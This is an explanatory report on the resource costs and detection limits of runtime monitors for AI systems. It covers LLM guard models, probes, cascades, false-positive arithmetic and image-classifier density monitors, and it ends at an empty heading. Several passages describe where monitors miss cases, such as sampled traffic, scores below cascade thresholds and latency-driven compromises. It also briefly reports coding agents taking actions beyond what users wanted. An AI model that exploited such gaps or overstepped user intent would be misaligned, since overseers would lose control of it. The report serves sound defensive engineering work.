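# How memory and latency budgets limit the runtime monitoring of deployed AI models

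## What a monitor costs and how its detection quality is measured

A runtime monitor is a program that checks an AI system while people are using it. It reads the system's inputs, outputs or intermediate values and flags anything that looks wrong. Safety engineers built such monitors for robots and vehicles before they were needed for chatbots. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for neural networks that interpret camera images. According to the survey, a good monitor keeps the system out of dangerous states, leaves it available for normal work, and stays within the execution time and hardware that the system can spare.

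Because hardware is limited, developers run a weaker check than they could build, or run a strong one on only part of the traffic, and accept some loss of detection. With unlimited hardware, they could have a strong model reread every exchange several times.

Much of the recent work concerns language models and agents (language models that run in a loop and call tools such as a web browser or a command line). *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor for such systems by which part of the record it reads, when it runs, and the function that turns the text into a suspicion score. The monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold the operator chose. Longer records, more frequent checks and larger scoring models all require more computing. Changing the threshold requires no extra computing, but it affects how many flags someone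 has to handle.

### Compute, memory and latency

Compute per input is the arithmetic in one check multiplied by the number of checks. Using a second language model about as capable as the one it monitors can double the compute needed for an exchange, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They study an option that needs less compute, called a probe. It is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text). The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds only its own few operations.

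The number of checks matters as much as their size. In *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), answers average 160 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 16 short sentences. The monitor is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On an average answer, it would run once if it checked only the finished answer, 16 times if it checked after every sentence, and 160 times if after every token.

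Memory is a separate budget, and a monitor that needs little computation can still need a lot of memory. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. It has about 30 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, so the weights alone fill roughly 30 gigabytes. Only about 3 billion of them are used to process any one token, so the model needs only as much computation per token as a much smaller one.

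Some monitors also store reference data, such as a record of the network's activations on normal examples. A language model that acts as a monitor needs memory for its KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let it continue a text without reprocessing it. The cache grows with the length of the text. Uber caps that length, partly to limit the cache's size and partly to limit the worst-case delay. The service rejects the 2.1% of production prompts that exceed the cap, so the guard model never classifies them. The cache also reduces computation. About 93% of the tokens in each of Uber's checks are the same instructions and policy text, so the system keeps the results for that part in memory and processes only the remaining 7%.

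Latency is the delay that the user or the system experiences. For language models, it includes the time to first token and the delay for each token after that. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet's main engineering standards body, defines "time to first token" as the time between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, and notes that it determines how responsive an application feels. For interactive use of one open model, MLCommons (2026), an industry group that runs speed tests for AI hardware, sets limits of 2.0 seconds to the first token for 99% of requests, and 15 milliseconds for each output token. A check of the user's prompt that takes 100 milliseconds uses a twentieth of the 2.0 seconds. A check that takes 36 milliseconds, the average for the guard model of Yu and colleagues, would more than triple the 15-millisecond delay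 per token if the model had to stop for it at every token.

Monitoring an agent adds a delay before each action. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, calculates the duration of a step as the sum of the model call, the tool call and the checks around them. The model call often takes tens of seconds and the tool call a few seconds at most. *SARC* recommends that a check take no longer than the tool call, since a check that needs another full language model call doubles the duration of every step.

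Average latency can hide slow requests. Operators usually state a latency limit as a percentile. A P99 of 100 milliseconds means that 99 requests in 100 finish within that time. On a single accelerator, Uber's guard model has a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds, but its P99 rises from 77 milliseconds at 5 requests per second to 104 at 50. A monitor that meets a 100-millisecond limit in light traffic can therefore miss it in heavy traffic, unless the operator adds hardware.

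### Blocking and asynchronous monitors

A blocking monitor has to return its result before the system releases an output or takes an action. An asynchronous monitor runs alongside the system or afterwards, so the user does not wait for it.

*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) describes a blocking monitor at Airbnb, a classifier that screens content for violations of the company's policy on pricing and payment transparency. The site calls the classifier thousands of times per minute and doesn't publish content until it returns a score, which it must do within 200 milliseconds. Two large commercial models in the paper's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, took about 900 milliseconds at the median and several seconds at P99, even with little reasoning, so they were too slow to use regardless of their accuracy. Airbnb instead fine-tuned a small model, which had a median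 latency of 35 milliseconds and about the same accuracy.

Uber's limit is tighter still, requiring 90% of guard calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Each exchange needs two calls, one before the agent starts and one before the user receives the reply. Uber could not get commercial models accessed through an external API to meet this limit consistently, because the network and the serving system added too much delay.

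Streaming lets the user read the answer as the model writes it, so a guard model can check the answer in parts. Yu and colleagues estimated the added delay for three schedules of the same 36-millisecond check. A single check after the full answer adds 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for a check after each of 16 sentences adds 576 milliseconds (16 × 36). In the third schedule, the model writes the next sentence while the guard model checks the last one, and the user receives only checked sentences. At 80 tokens per second, a ten-token sentence takes 125 milliseconds to write, so each check finishes before the next sentence does, and only the final check adds delay, of 36 milliseconds. The delay grows when the model writes a sentence faster than the guard model can check it. At 320 tokens per second, a sentence takes about 31 milliseconds to write, so the checks fall slightly further behind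 with each sentence, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

These totals omit some of the user's waiting time. With a single check at the end, the system must either let the user read the answer before the verdict arrives or hold back the whole answer, which at 80 tokens per second leaves the screen blank for two seconds. The overlapping schedule holds back only the first sentence.

Running a check in parallel also adds latency. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) compares two arrangements on long requests to a model with 31 billion parameters. A monitor that read the input while the model was answering raised the median time by 17%, from 46.8 to 54.8 seconds. A monitor that reviewed the finished draft raised the median by 48%, to 69.4 seconds.

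An asynchronous monitor avoids all of these limits, so it can be large and slow. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies use such monitors on agents that work inside the company: a separate model reviews transcripts of what the agents did, and people examine whatever it flags. But some harm is irreversible, such as when an agent sends data that nobody can then recall. Pramod and colleagues therefore count a detection only if the monitor's first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harmful goal. In their test set, the median length of that window is ten messages when a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and two when the harmful instruction arrives inside a tool's output. An asynchronous monitor that lags by more than that can't prevent the harm, though reporting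 it afterward still has some value.

### Ways to spend less

Compressing a density model can reduce a monitor's memory use. A density model summarizes normal data and scores how rare a new input is, and the monitor flags inputs that look too rare. The model needs no examples of bad cases, but it can be large because it has to describe the usual behavior of the many numbers a network's layers produce for each input. Ferreira and colleagues cite monitors that keep only one bit per neuron, recording whether it was active, and store the resulting patterns compactly. This takes far less memory but loses the information about how strongly each neuron responded.

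Another option is to replace the description of normal data with a learned anomaly score, the output of a classifier trained to separate acceptable from unacceptable cases. In language models, the usual example is a probe. The classifier can be tiny because it only has to represent the boundary between two classes, not everything normal data looks like. But its score may mean little if the traffic differs from the training examples, a problem called distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues had this problem when they applied probes trained on short prompts to very long ones.

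Developers can also keep the compute-heavy monitor and check only a sample of the traffic. Compute use and detection both fall in proportion to the share checked. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases it checks will catch about 8% of all bad cases if it checks a random tenth of the traffic. This is poor protection against a single catastrophic request, but it will probably still detect behaviour that recurs hundreds of times.

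### Cascades

A cascade combines a cheap monitor with an expensive one. The cheap monitor checks everything and escalates the suspicious cases to the expensive monitor. If the cheap check costs c₁ per input, the expensive one c₂, and the escalation rate q is the share of traffic that goes on to the second stage, the average cost per input is

c₁ + q·c₂

If the first check uses a hundredth as much compute as the second and escalates 5% of the traffic, the cascade uses 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 times as much compute as running the second check on all traffic.

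Running the second stage only on escalated cases saves resources but limits recall, the share of truly bad cases that a monitor flags. Suppose the first stage escalates a share r₁ of the bad cases and the second stage flags a share r₂ of the bad cases it receives. If the system can flag only escalated cases, its recall is r₁·r₂, which cannot exceed r₁ however good the second stage is. Developers therefore set the first stage to escalate cases on weak evidence and use the second stage to filter out the harmless ones.

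Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a cascade of this kind to block actions, but not text. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a language model first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the first answer is to block, the same model reviews the same record again and reasons in writing before it decides. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full cascade 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the full cascade 17%. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct ones. Nearly all tool calls are harmless, so q is close to 8.5%.

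The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since revised the system. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but these figures are not directly comparable with the 17% because they come from a different test.

The cost formula also makes a cascade's latency look better than it is. The average delay follows the same pattern as the average cost, but each escalated case waits for both stages in full. If a cascade escalates more than 1% of its traffic, the slow stage determines the P99 latency. Under a deadline like Airbnb's, a slow second stage is of little use even if it rarely runs.

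In some designs the first stage can also flag inputs by itself. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower one, immediately flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. This avoids running the second stage on obvious cases. The share of bad inputs the system can catch is still limited, because no later check reads those that score below the lower threshold.

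### Recall, false positives and rare events

Recall means little without the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable cases that a monitor wrongly flags, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. The third quantity is the base rate, which is how common bad cases are in the traffic. It is a property of the traffic rather than the monitor, and it can make a monitor useless even when its recall is high and its false-positive rate is low.

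If a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them bad, a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% will flag 80 of the bad exchanges and miss 20. It will also flag about 10,000 good ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its roughly 10,080 flags will be correct. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each flag, reviewing one day's flags will take 336 hours. Accuracy, the share of all exchanges that the monitor classifies correctly, is not a useful measure here because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.999%.

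*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of flags that are true, which statisticians call precision. With base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f, it is

π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

When bad cases are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, and precision depends mostly on the ratio of π to f. In the example, raising recall from 80% to 100% would add 20 true flags but leave the 10,000 false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would remove 9,000 of them. The monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 8 in a million for half of its flags to be true at 80% recall.

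When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), with its threshold set for 80% recall, produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

False positives also accumulate when a monitor checks the same piece of work repeatedly. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% rate gives a 40% chance over ten checks. Under the same assumption, Claude Code's rate of 0.4% per action gives about a 33% chance over a session of 100 checked actions. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured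 per message, per action or per conversation. Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms by letting the session continue, so the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way.

### Comparing monitors

An operator can raise the recall of any monitor that produces a score by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. Two recall figures are therefore comparable only at the same false-positive rate. In one test by Yu and colleagues, the guard model WildGuard caught 77.9% of unsafe answers by the first sentence, and their own SentGuard caught 76.3%. However, WildGuard also wrongly flagged 23.8% of safe answers, compared with 7.9% for SentGuard.

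Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common average of recall and precision, because it changes with the share of bad cases, which is much higher in benchmarks than in real use. They instead report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. This allows a fair comparison between monitors, but the 10% limit is loose for a large service. In the example above, a 10% rate would mean a million false flags a day.

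Equalising the false-alarm rate requires a pool of good cases, and the measured rate depends on the pool. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold at the score that flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from one public collection of conversations. The same thresholds flag between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection. Establishing a low rate also takes many good cases. Gao shows that an operator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most α needs at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α) independent good cases, which is 59 for a rate of 5% and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

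Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

AUROC gives false-positive rates that nobody would use the same weight as usable ones. Rates below 0.1% span a thousandth of the curve's width, so a monitor could lose all of its recall there and its AUROC would fall by no more than 0.001. Suppose one monitor ranks 80% of bad cases above every good case and cannot distinguish the other 20% from good cases. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A second monitor that ranks every bad case above 90% of the good cases and below the remaining 10% also has an AUROC of 0.90. At a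 false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first catches 80% of the bad cases and the second catches none.

Gao found gaps nearly that wide in real monitors. One that predicted from activations and text whether an input was high-stakes had an AUROC of 0.957, and detected 64% of the positive cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. Another, which read an agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out an injected instruction, had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at its own 5% threshold. Gao treats the second result as provisional because the plan called for at least 40 positive cases. Thresholds set for 10% false alarms on the calibration data also produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data.

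## Density monitors for an image classifier and how they are compressed

An image classifier assigns every image to one of the classes it learned in training, even a photograph that belongs to none of them. A density monitor can catch some of these images, which researchers call out-of-distribution, by comparing the classifier's activations for the new image with its activations for the training images.

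Most of the methods in this section date from 2017 to 2022, and the networks they monitored are small by today's standards. The methods are still a good starting point for studying memory use, because their descriptions of the same kind of normal data range in size from ten gigabytes down to three megabytes.

The running example is ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network has about 25.6 million parameters, which take 102 MB at 4 bytes each, and needs roughly 4 billion multiplications to classify one image. The layers before the last one reduce the image to 2,048 activations, which the last layer uses to classify it. The monitors below take the same activations as input.

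### Storing every training image

The most direct approach, used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), is to store the activations of all the training images. The monitor scales the stored vectors to length 1 in advance, then scales a new image's activations the same way to get a vector z. It computes the distance from z to every stored vector, sorts the distances, and flags the image if the k-th smallest, r_k, is above a threshold.

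This distance is a measure of density. A ball of radius r_k around z contains k of the n stored vectors, so the density near z is roughly the share k/n divided by the size of the ball:

p(z) ≈ k / (n · c · r_k^(m−1))

Here m is the number of activations, 2,048, and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000, which is close to the number of training images per class, so an image's distance is low only if about a class's worth of training images is nearby.

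The stored vectors take up 1.28 million × 2,048 × 4 bytes, or 10.5 GB, a hundred times as much as the classifier. A full search takes 2.6 billion multiplications, about two thirds as many as running the classifier.

Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of normal images, a false-positive rate of 5%. They tested it on four collections of images whose classes do not overlap with ImageNet's. Its recall, the share of these unfamiliar images that it flagged, averaged 45.3%. Recall was 89.1% on textures but only 21.9% on Places, a collection of scenes. The paper reports the share that the monitor wrongly accepts, so the recall figures here are 100% minus that share.

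For comparison, a monitor that flags images when the classifier's highest class probability is low had a recall of 33.1%. A monitor based on the energy score, which combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes, reached 41.6%. Neither stores reference data. Using 10.5 GB of memory to store it improved recall by less than four percentage points over the energy score.

The stored vectors were much more useful when the researchers used contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar activations to images of the same class and different activations to images of different classes. With a ResNet-50 trained this way, the nearest-neighbour monitor had a recall of 61.5%. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 is also essential. Unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker activations, which puts their vectors close together and makes the images look normal. Without the rescaling, the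 monitor missed about 99% of unfamiliar images.

Classification took 10.3 milliseconds per image with the full search and 7.0 without it. The 3.3-millisecond difference probably understates the delay for a single image. Reading 10.5 GB in that time would require a memory speed of more than 3 terabytes per second, so the researchers probably searched for many images at once and read each stored vector once per batch. A car's camera supplies images one at a time, so a monitor there would have to read the entire store for each image.

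### Keeping fewer vectors or smaller ones

Sun and colleagues also ran the monitor with a random 1% of the training images, about 13 per class, as its reference data. The monitor still checks every incoming image. This reduces memory to 105 MB, about the size of the classifier, and the search to 26 million multiplications. The measured time was 7.0 milliseconds, so the search added no visible delay.

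The loss of detection was negligible. Recall went from 45.3% to 45.7% with ordinary training, and from 61.5% to 60.8% with contrastive training.

The formula above may explain this. When the researchers cut n to 1% of its original value, they also cut k from 1,000 to 10, so k/n stayed the same and the ball kept about the same radius. A count of 10 has a typical error of about 32%, compared with 3% for a count of 1,000, but the radius varies with only a very small power of the density. Even if the activations varied in only 20 independent directions, a 32% error in the density would change the radius by about 1.4%.

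Using a small sample may still make the monitor less accurate on rare kinds of normal images. Suppose 1% of the photographs in a class show an unusual variant. The full data contain about 13 of these, but a 1% sample most likely contains none, so the monitor may start flagging the variant. Average recall at a fixed 5% false-positive rate would not reveal this, because it doesn't show which normal images the monitor flags.

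Some changes that added little overhead mattered far more than the size of the reference set. When Sun and colleagues clipped unusually large activations before measuring distances, recall rose from 61.5% to 73.6%. Clipping requires the monitor to store one more number, the clipping threshold.

Another way to save memory is to keep a vector for every image but store it less precisely. Product quantisation cuts each vector of 2,048 numbers into 64 pieces of 32 numbers. For each of the 64 positions, a clustering algorithm finds 256 typical pieces. The monitor then replaces each piece with the index of the closest typical piece, which fits in one byte, so a vector takes 64 bytes instead of 8,192. The whole training set takes 82 MB, plus 2 MB for the lists of typical pieces.

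The search also takes less computation. For a new image, the monitor computes the distance from each of its 64 pieces to the 256 typical ones, which takes about 0.5 million multiplications. It then estimates the distance to each stored image by looking up 64 of these results and adding them, which takes about 82 million additions across all the stored images. Sun and colleagues used exact distances in their tests, so their results don't show how much such codes would worsen detection. Applying both methods would bring the total memory to about 3 MB, most of it for the lists of typical pieces.

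### Summarising each class by its average

The monitor needs less memory still if it discards the individual images and keeps a statistical summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. For an image with activations f, the monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

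min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions in which normal images vary a lot.

For ResNet-50, the 1,000 means take 8.2 MB and the matrix takes 16.8 MB, for a total of 25 MB. Most of the saving depends on all classes sharing one matrix. Separate matrices would take 16.8 GB, more than the original vectors. They would also be unusable in this form, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 activations has no inverse when it is computed from only about 1,280 images.

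Applying the matrix separately for each class takes 4.2 billion multiplications, about as many as running the classifier. The monitor can instead transform f once, which takes 4.2 million multiplications, and compare the result with 1,000 means transformed in advance, which takes another 2 million.

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured a recall of 12.6% with this summary, against 45.3% for nearest neighbours on the same network. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. With contrastive training, a related method that also uses Gaussians had a recall of 36.8%, against 61.5% for nearest neighbours. The gap was much narrower on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in only ten classes, at 62.1% against 70.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor ImageNet result to the larger number of classes and more complex data, which fit the Gaussian assumption less well. Their statistical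 test of the activations also rejected a normal distribution for each class.

Nearest-neighbour monitors are not always more accurate than Mahalanobis monitors, however. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, Mahalanobis distance detected 90.8% of them for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and nearest neighbours detected 72.0%. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 monitors on a small network that reads handwritten digits. When the unfamiliar inputs were Japanese characters, two versions of the Mahalanobis monitor had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98, and the nearest-neighbour monitor had 0.10. On digits with inverted colours, the nearest-neighbour monitor had an AUROC of 0, meaning it ranked every inverted image as more normal than every uninverted one. A result that extreme may reflect the implementation as much as the method. Still, the ranking of the monitors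 changed with almost every kind of unfamiliar input tested, so one benchmark can't establish how much a compression method reduces detection in general.

### The cost of a backward pass

Lee and colleagues got much better results by adding computation. The monitor first finds the nearest class, then runs the network backwards to calculate how each pixel affects the distance to that class. It changes every pixel slightly to reduce that distance and runs the altered image through the network again. Normal images tend to move closer to their class than unfamiliar ones do, which makes the two easier to separate. The monitor can also repeat the procedure at several layers and add up the scores.

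In a test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the plain distance had a recall of 54.5% at a 5% false-positive rate. Altering the image raised this to 92.3%. Using several layers without altering the image gave 91.5%, and combining the two methods gave 96.4%.

A forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass take far more computation than the distance calculation. *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) reports operation counts and measured graphics-processor memory use for several monitors. The full Mahalanobis method required four times as much computation as classifying the image, in part because of the backward pass and in part because of large matrix multiplications at the intermediate layers. Most of the other methods also added substantial computation and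 memory use. The most demanding used two separate models that generate an image pixel by pixel, so each check needed many passes.

The study did not measure time, but Sun and colleagues found that their Mahalanobis monitor took 35.8 milliseconds per image. That was five times as long as the classifier alone and more than three times as long as the full nearest-neighbour search, which uses more memory. A developer with a strict latency limit would have to drop the backward pass and would lose much of the detection performance that made the method attractive.

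### Storing only the limits of normal activity

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used a simpler summary. For each class, their monitor stores the smallest and largest value that each neuron reached on correctly classified training images. These limits form a box. When the classifier assigns a new image to a class, the monitor flags the image if any neuron's value is outside the limits for that class.

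For ResNet-50, the limits would take 2 × 2,048 × 1,000 × 4 bytes, or about 16 MB. The check needs at most 4,096 comparisons and no multiplications. More training images do not increase the memory. The developer can also divide a class into several clusters, each with its own box, which multiplies the memory for that class by the number of clusters.

A box ignores how neurons vary together. If two neurons are always either both high or both low on normal images, the box will still accept an image in which one is high and the other low. Henzinger and colleagues tried adding limits for pairs of neurons. ResNet-50 has about 2.1 million such pairs per class, so storing even one limit per pair for every class would take 8.4 GB. On handwritten digits, checking the test images took 121 seconds with the pairwise limits and 2 seconds with plain boxes. Plain boxes on four layers also caught more unfamiliar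 images than the pairwise version on one layer, with fewer false alarms. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered more precise shapes but also chose boxes, partly because the alternatives take more memory to store and more time to check.

The published tests used small networks, and tight boxes may not work on ResNet-50. If a class has n training images, the chance that a new normal image takes a given neuron outside its training range is about 2/(n + 1). With 1,280 images, this is 0.16%. Across 2,048 neurons, a normal image would put about three outside their ranges on average, and if the neurons were independent, the monitor would reject about 96% of normal images. Real neurons are correlated, so the true rejection rate would be lower, but probably still too high. In the digit network, which has a layer of 40 neurons and 6,000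 training images per class, the average number of neurons outside their ranges would be only 0.013.

Developers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but larger boxes also accept more unfamiliar images. Henzinger and colleagues made each box 10% larger for German traffic signs, where they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class. On a laptop, checking several layers took less than a millisecond per image.

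### Storing on/off patterns

An even coarser description keeps one bit per neuron. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, stored every on/off pattern that occurred on correctly classified training images. The monitor flags a new image if its pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than γ bits.

A plain list of ResNet-50's patterns would take 256 bytes per image, or 328 MB in total. Cheng and colleagues instead used binary decision diagrams, graphs of yes-or-no questions in which different patterns share their common parts. The time to check a pattern then depends on the number of neurons, not the number of stored patterns. But the graph can become very large. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at about 200 neurons, and Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory, with 8 GB available, while building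 a graph for 84. Such a monitor could therefore read only a small part of ResNet-50's 2,048 activations. Cheng and colleagues suggest choosing the neurons that most influence the predicted class, and in one test they monitored a quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer.

Another problem with ResNet-50 is that most bits would be 1 for almost any image. Each of its 2,048 activations is an average over 49 positions in the image, so it is zero only if the neuron was inactive at all of them. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a later method that avoids decision diagrams and sets the cut-off for a bit at a chosen percentile instead of zero. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record which range its value is in. Two bits per neuron would double the list to 656 MB.

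When Cheng and colleagues loosened such a monitor, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Their digit classifier was wrong on 1.19% of test images. With γ = 0, so that only exact matches passed, the monitor flagged 7.66% of all images, and 10.7% of those flags were real errors, so it caught about 69% of the errors. With γ = 2, it flagged 0.6% of images and 31.7% of the flags were real errors, but it caught 16% of the errors. The false-positive rate fell from about 6.9% to 0.4%.

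One advantage of boxes and exact patterns over the statistical methods is that they never flag an image the developer used to build them. A flag therefore proves that the network's activity differs from anything recorded in training, although the classifier's answer may still be correct. Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes such a monitor easier to certify for use in vehicles.

### Estimating density from hash counts

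The smallest monitor in this comparison stores only counts, not images or class summaries. Luo and Shrivastava (2017) developed it in *Arrays of (locality-sensitive) Count Estimators (ACE)* for fast data streams such as network traffic. They wanted it to fit in a processor's cache, a few megabytes of memory that is 2 to 10 times as fast as main memory.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns a vector into a short code. Each bit of the code records which side of a random plane through the origin the vector is on. Two vectors at an angle θ get different bits only if the plane passes between them, which happens with probability θ/π, so they get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π.

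Repeating this with K = 15 random planes and joining the bits gives a 15-bit code. Two vectors get the same code only if they agree on all 15 bits, which has a probability of (1 − θ/π)¹⁵. This probability falls from 42% at an angle of 10 degrees to 6.5% at 30 degrees, 0.23% at 60 degrees and 0.003% at 90 degrees, so similar vectors share a code far more often than dissimilar ones.

Now make an array with one counter for each of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible codes. For every training vector, compute the code and add 1 to the matching counter, then discard the vector. To check a new vector q, compute its code and read the counter. The count is the number of training vectors with the same code. Each training vector x contributes 1 with the probability just given and 0 otherwise, so the expected count is the sum of those probabilities:

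E[count] = Σ over x of (1 − θ(q, x)/π)^K

This sum is large when many training vectors are at a small angle to q. As *Sub-linear Memory Sketches for Near Neighbor Search on Streaming Data* (2019) explains, it is a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate the density at a point by adding up its similarity to each point in the data.

A single count is unreliable because it depends on where the 15 random planes fall. Luo and Shrivastava therefore used 50 arrays, each with its own random planes, and averaged the 50 counts. The average has the same expected value as a single count but a fiftieth of the variance. The monitor flags q if the average is far enough below the typical value for normal data. With two bytes per counter, the arrays take 50 × 32,768 × 2 bytes, or 3.3 MB, regardless of the number of training vectors.

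Besides the counters, the monitor needs 750 random planes to compute the 50 codes. For ResNet-50, each plane has 2,048 numbers, so storing the planes at 4 bytes a number takes 6 MB, more than the counters. Computing the codes directly takes 1.5 million multiplications, which is little computation compared with the classifier's. To avoid storing the planes, the monitor can regenerate them from stored random seeds, which takes extra computation, or use a faster type of projection.

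Luo and Shrivastava tested ACE on three datasets with 9 to 36 numbers per record. On the largest, which has about 597,000 records of web traffic, ACE was at least 60 times as fast as the best competing method, and they describe its accuracy as competitive. None of the datasets consisted of neural network activations, and a calculation suggests that the same settings would be too coarse for ResNet-50.

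Suppose a normal image is at 30 degrees to the 1,280 training images of its class and at right angles to all the others. Its expected count is about 122, with 83 from its own class and 39 from the rest. An unfamiliar image at right angles to every training image has an expected count of about 39, so the monitor can distinguish the two images. But ResNet-50's activations are never negative, so unrelated images are usually less than 90 degrees apart. If they were 60 degrees apart, they would add about 2,900 to every count, and the 83 from the right class would hardly be noticeable.

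Subtracting the average activation from every vector first would move the angles to unrelated images back towards 90 degrees. Longer codes would also help. With K = 20, the image's own class contributes 33 and the unrelated images at right angles contribute only about 1. But each array then needs a million counters, and the 50 arrays take 105 MB, the same as the 1% sample of stored vectors.

Luo and Shrivastava also showed that 50 arrays estimate the density more accurately than 50 randomly sampled vectors, but the arrays used far more memory. One array takes 65 KB, enough for about 450 records of 36 numbers, so a sample given the same memory could have been hundreds of times larger. The comparison is more favorable to the arrays when vectors have 2,048 numbers, because the 3.3 MB taken by 50 arrays holds only 400 such vectors, fewer than one for every two classes.

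RACE, a later version of the method, repeats the arrays in the same way. *Sublinear Sketches for Approximate Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Density Estimation* (2025) describes how RACE divides the counts into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so a few unlucky codes can't distort the result. *A One-Pass Private Sketch for Most Machine Learning Tasks* (2020) reports that RACE estimates density with an error of 1% from a 4 MB array. This figure is the error of the density estimate, not a detection rate. A monitor has to be accurate where density is low, which is where relative error is usually largest because the counts are small.

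### The methods side by side

The table gives the monitors' resource requirements for ResNet-50. In the formulas, f is the vector of 2,048 activations, z is f rescaled to length 1, and c is a class. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 5% on the four ImageNet test collections, with ordinary training.

| Method | What the monitor computes | Memory | Operations per image | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
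| Nearest neighbours, all images | Distance from z to the 1,000th nearest stored vector | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion multiplications | 45.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of images | Distance from z to the 10th nearest stored vector | 105 MB | 26 million multiplications | 45.7% |
| Nearest neighbours, 64-byte codes | Approximate distance, as a sum of 64 stored results | 82 MB, plus 2 MB for the typical pieces | 0.5 million multiplications, 82 million additions | Not tested |
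| Mahalanobis distance | min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) | 25 MB | 6 million multiplications, without the backward pass | 12.6% |
| Boxes | Whether min_c,i ≤ f_i ≤ max_c,i for every neuron i | 16 MB | Up to 4,096 comparisons | Not tested |
| On/off patterns, as a list | Number of bits that differ from the nearest pattern of class c | 328 MB | 2.6 million bit comparisons | Not tested |
| Hash counts (ACE) | Average of 50 counters | 3.3 MB, plus the random planes | 1.5 million multiplications | Not tested |

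Going from all the images to 1% of them is the only compression step with a measured, negligible loss on this network. The Mahalanobis figure shows that a smaller summary can be much worse, and these studies include no ImageNet results for the smallest monitors.

### Small devices and language models

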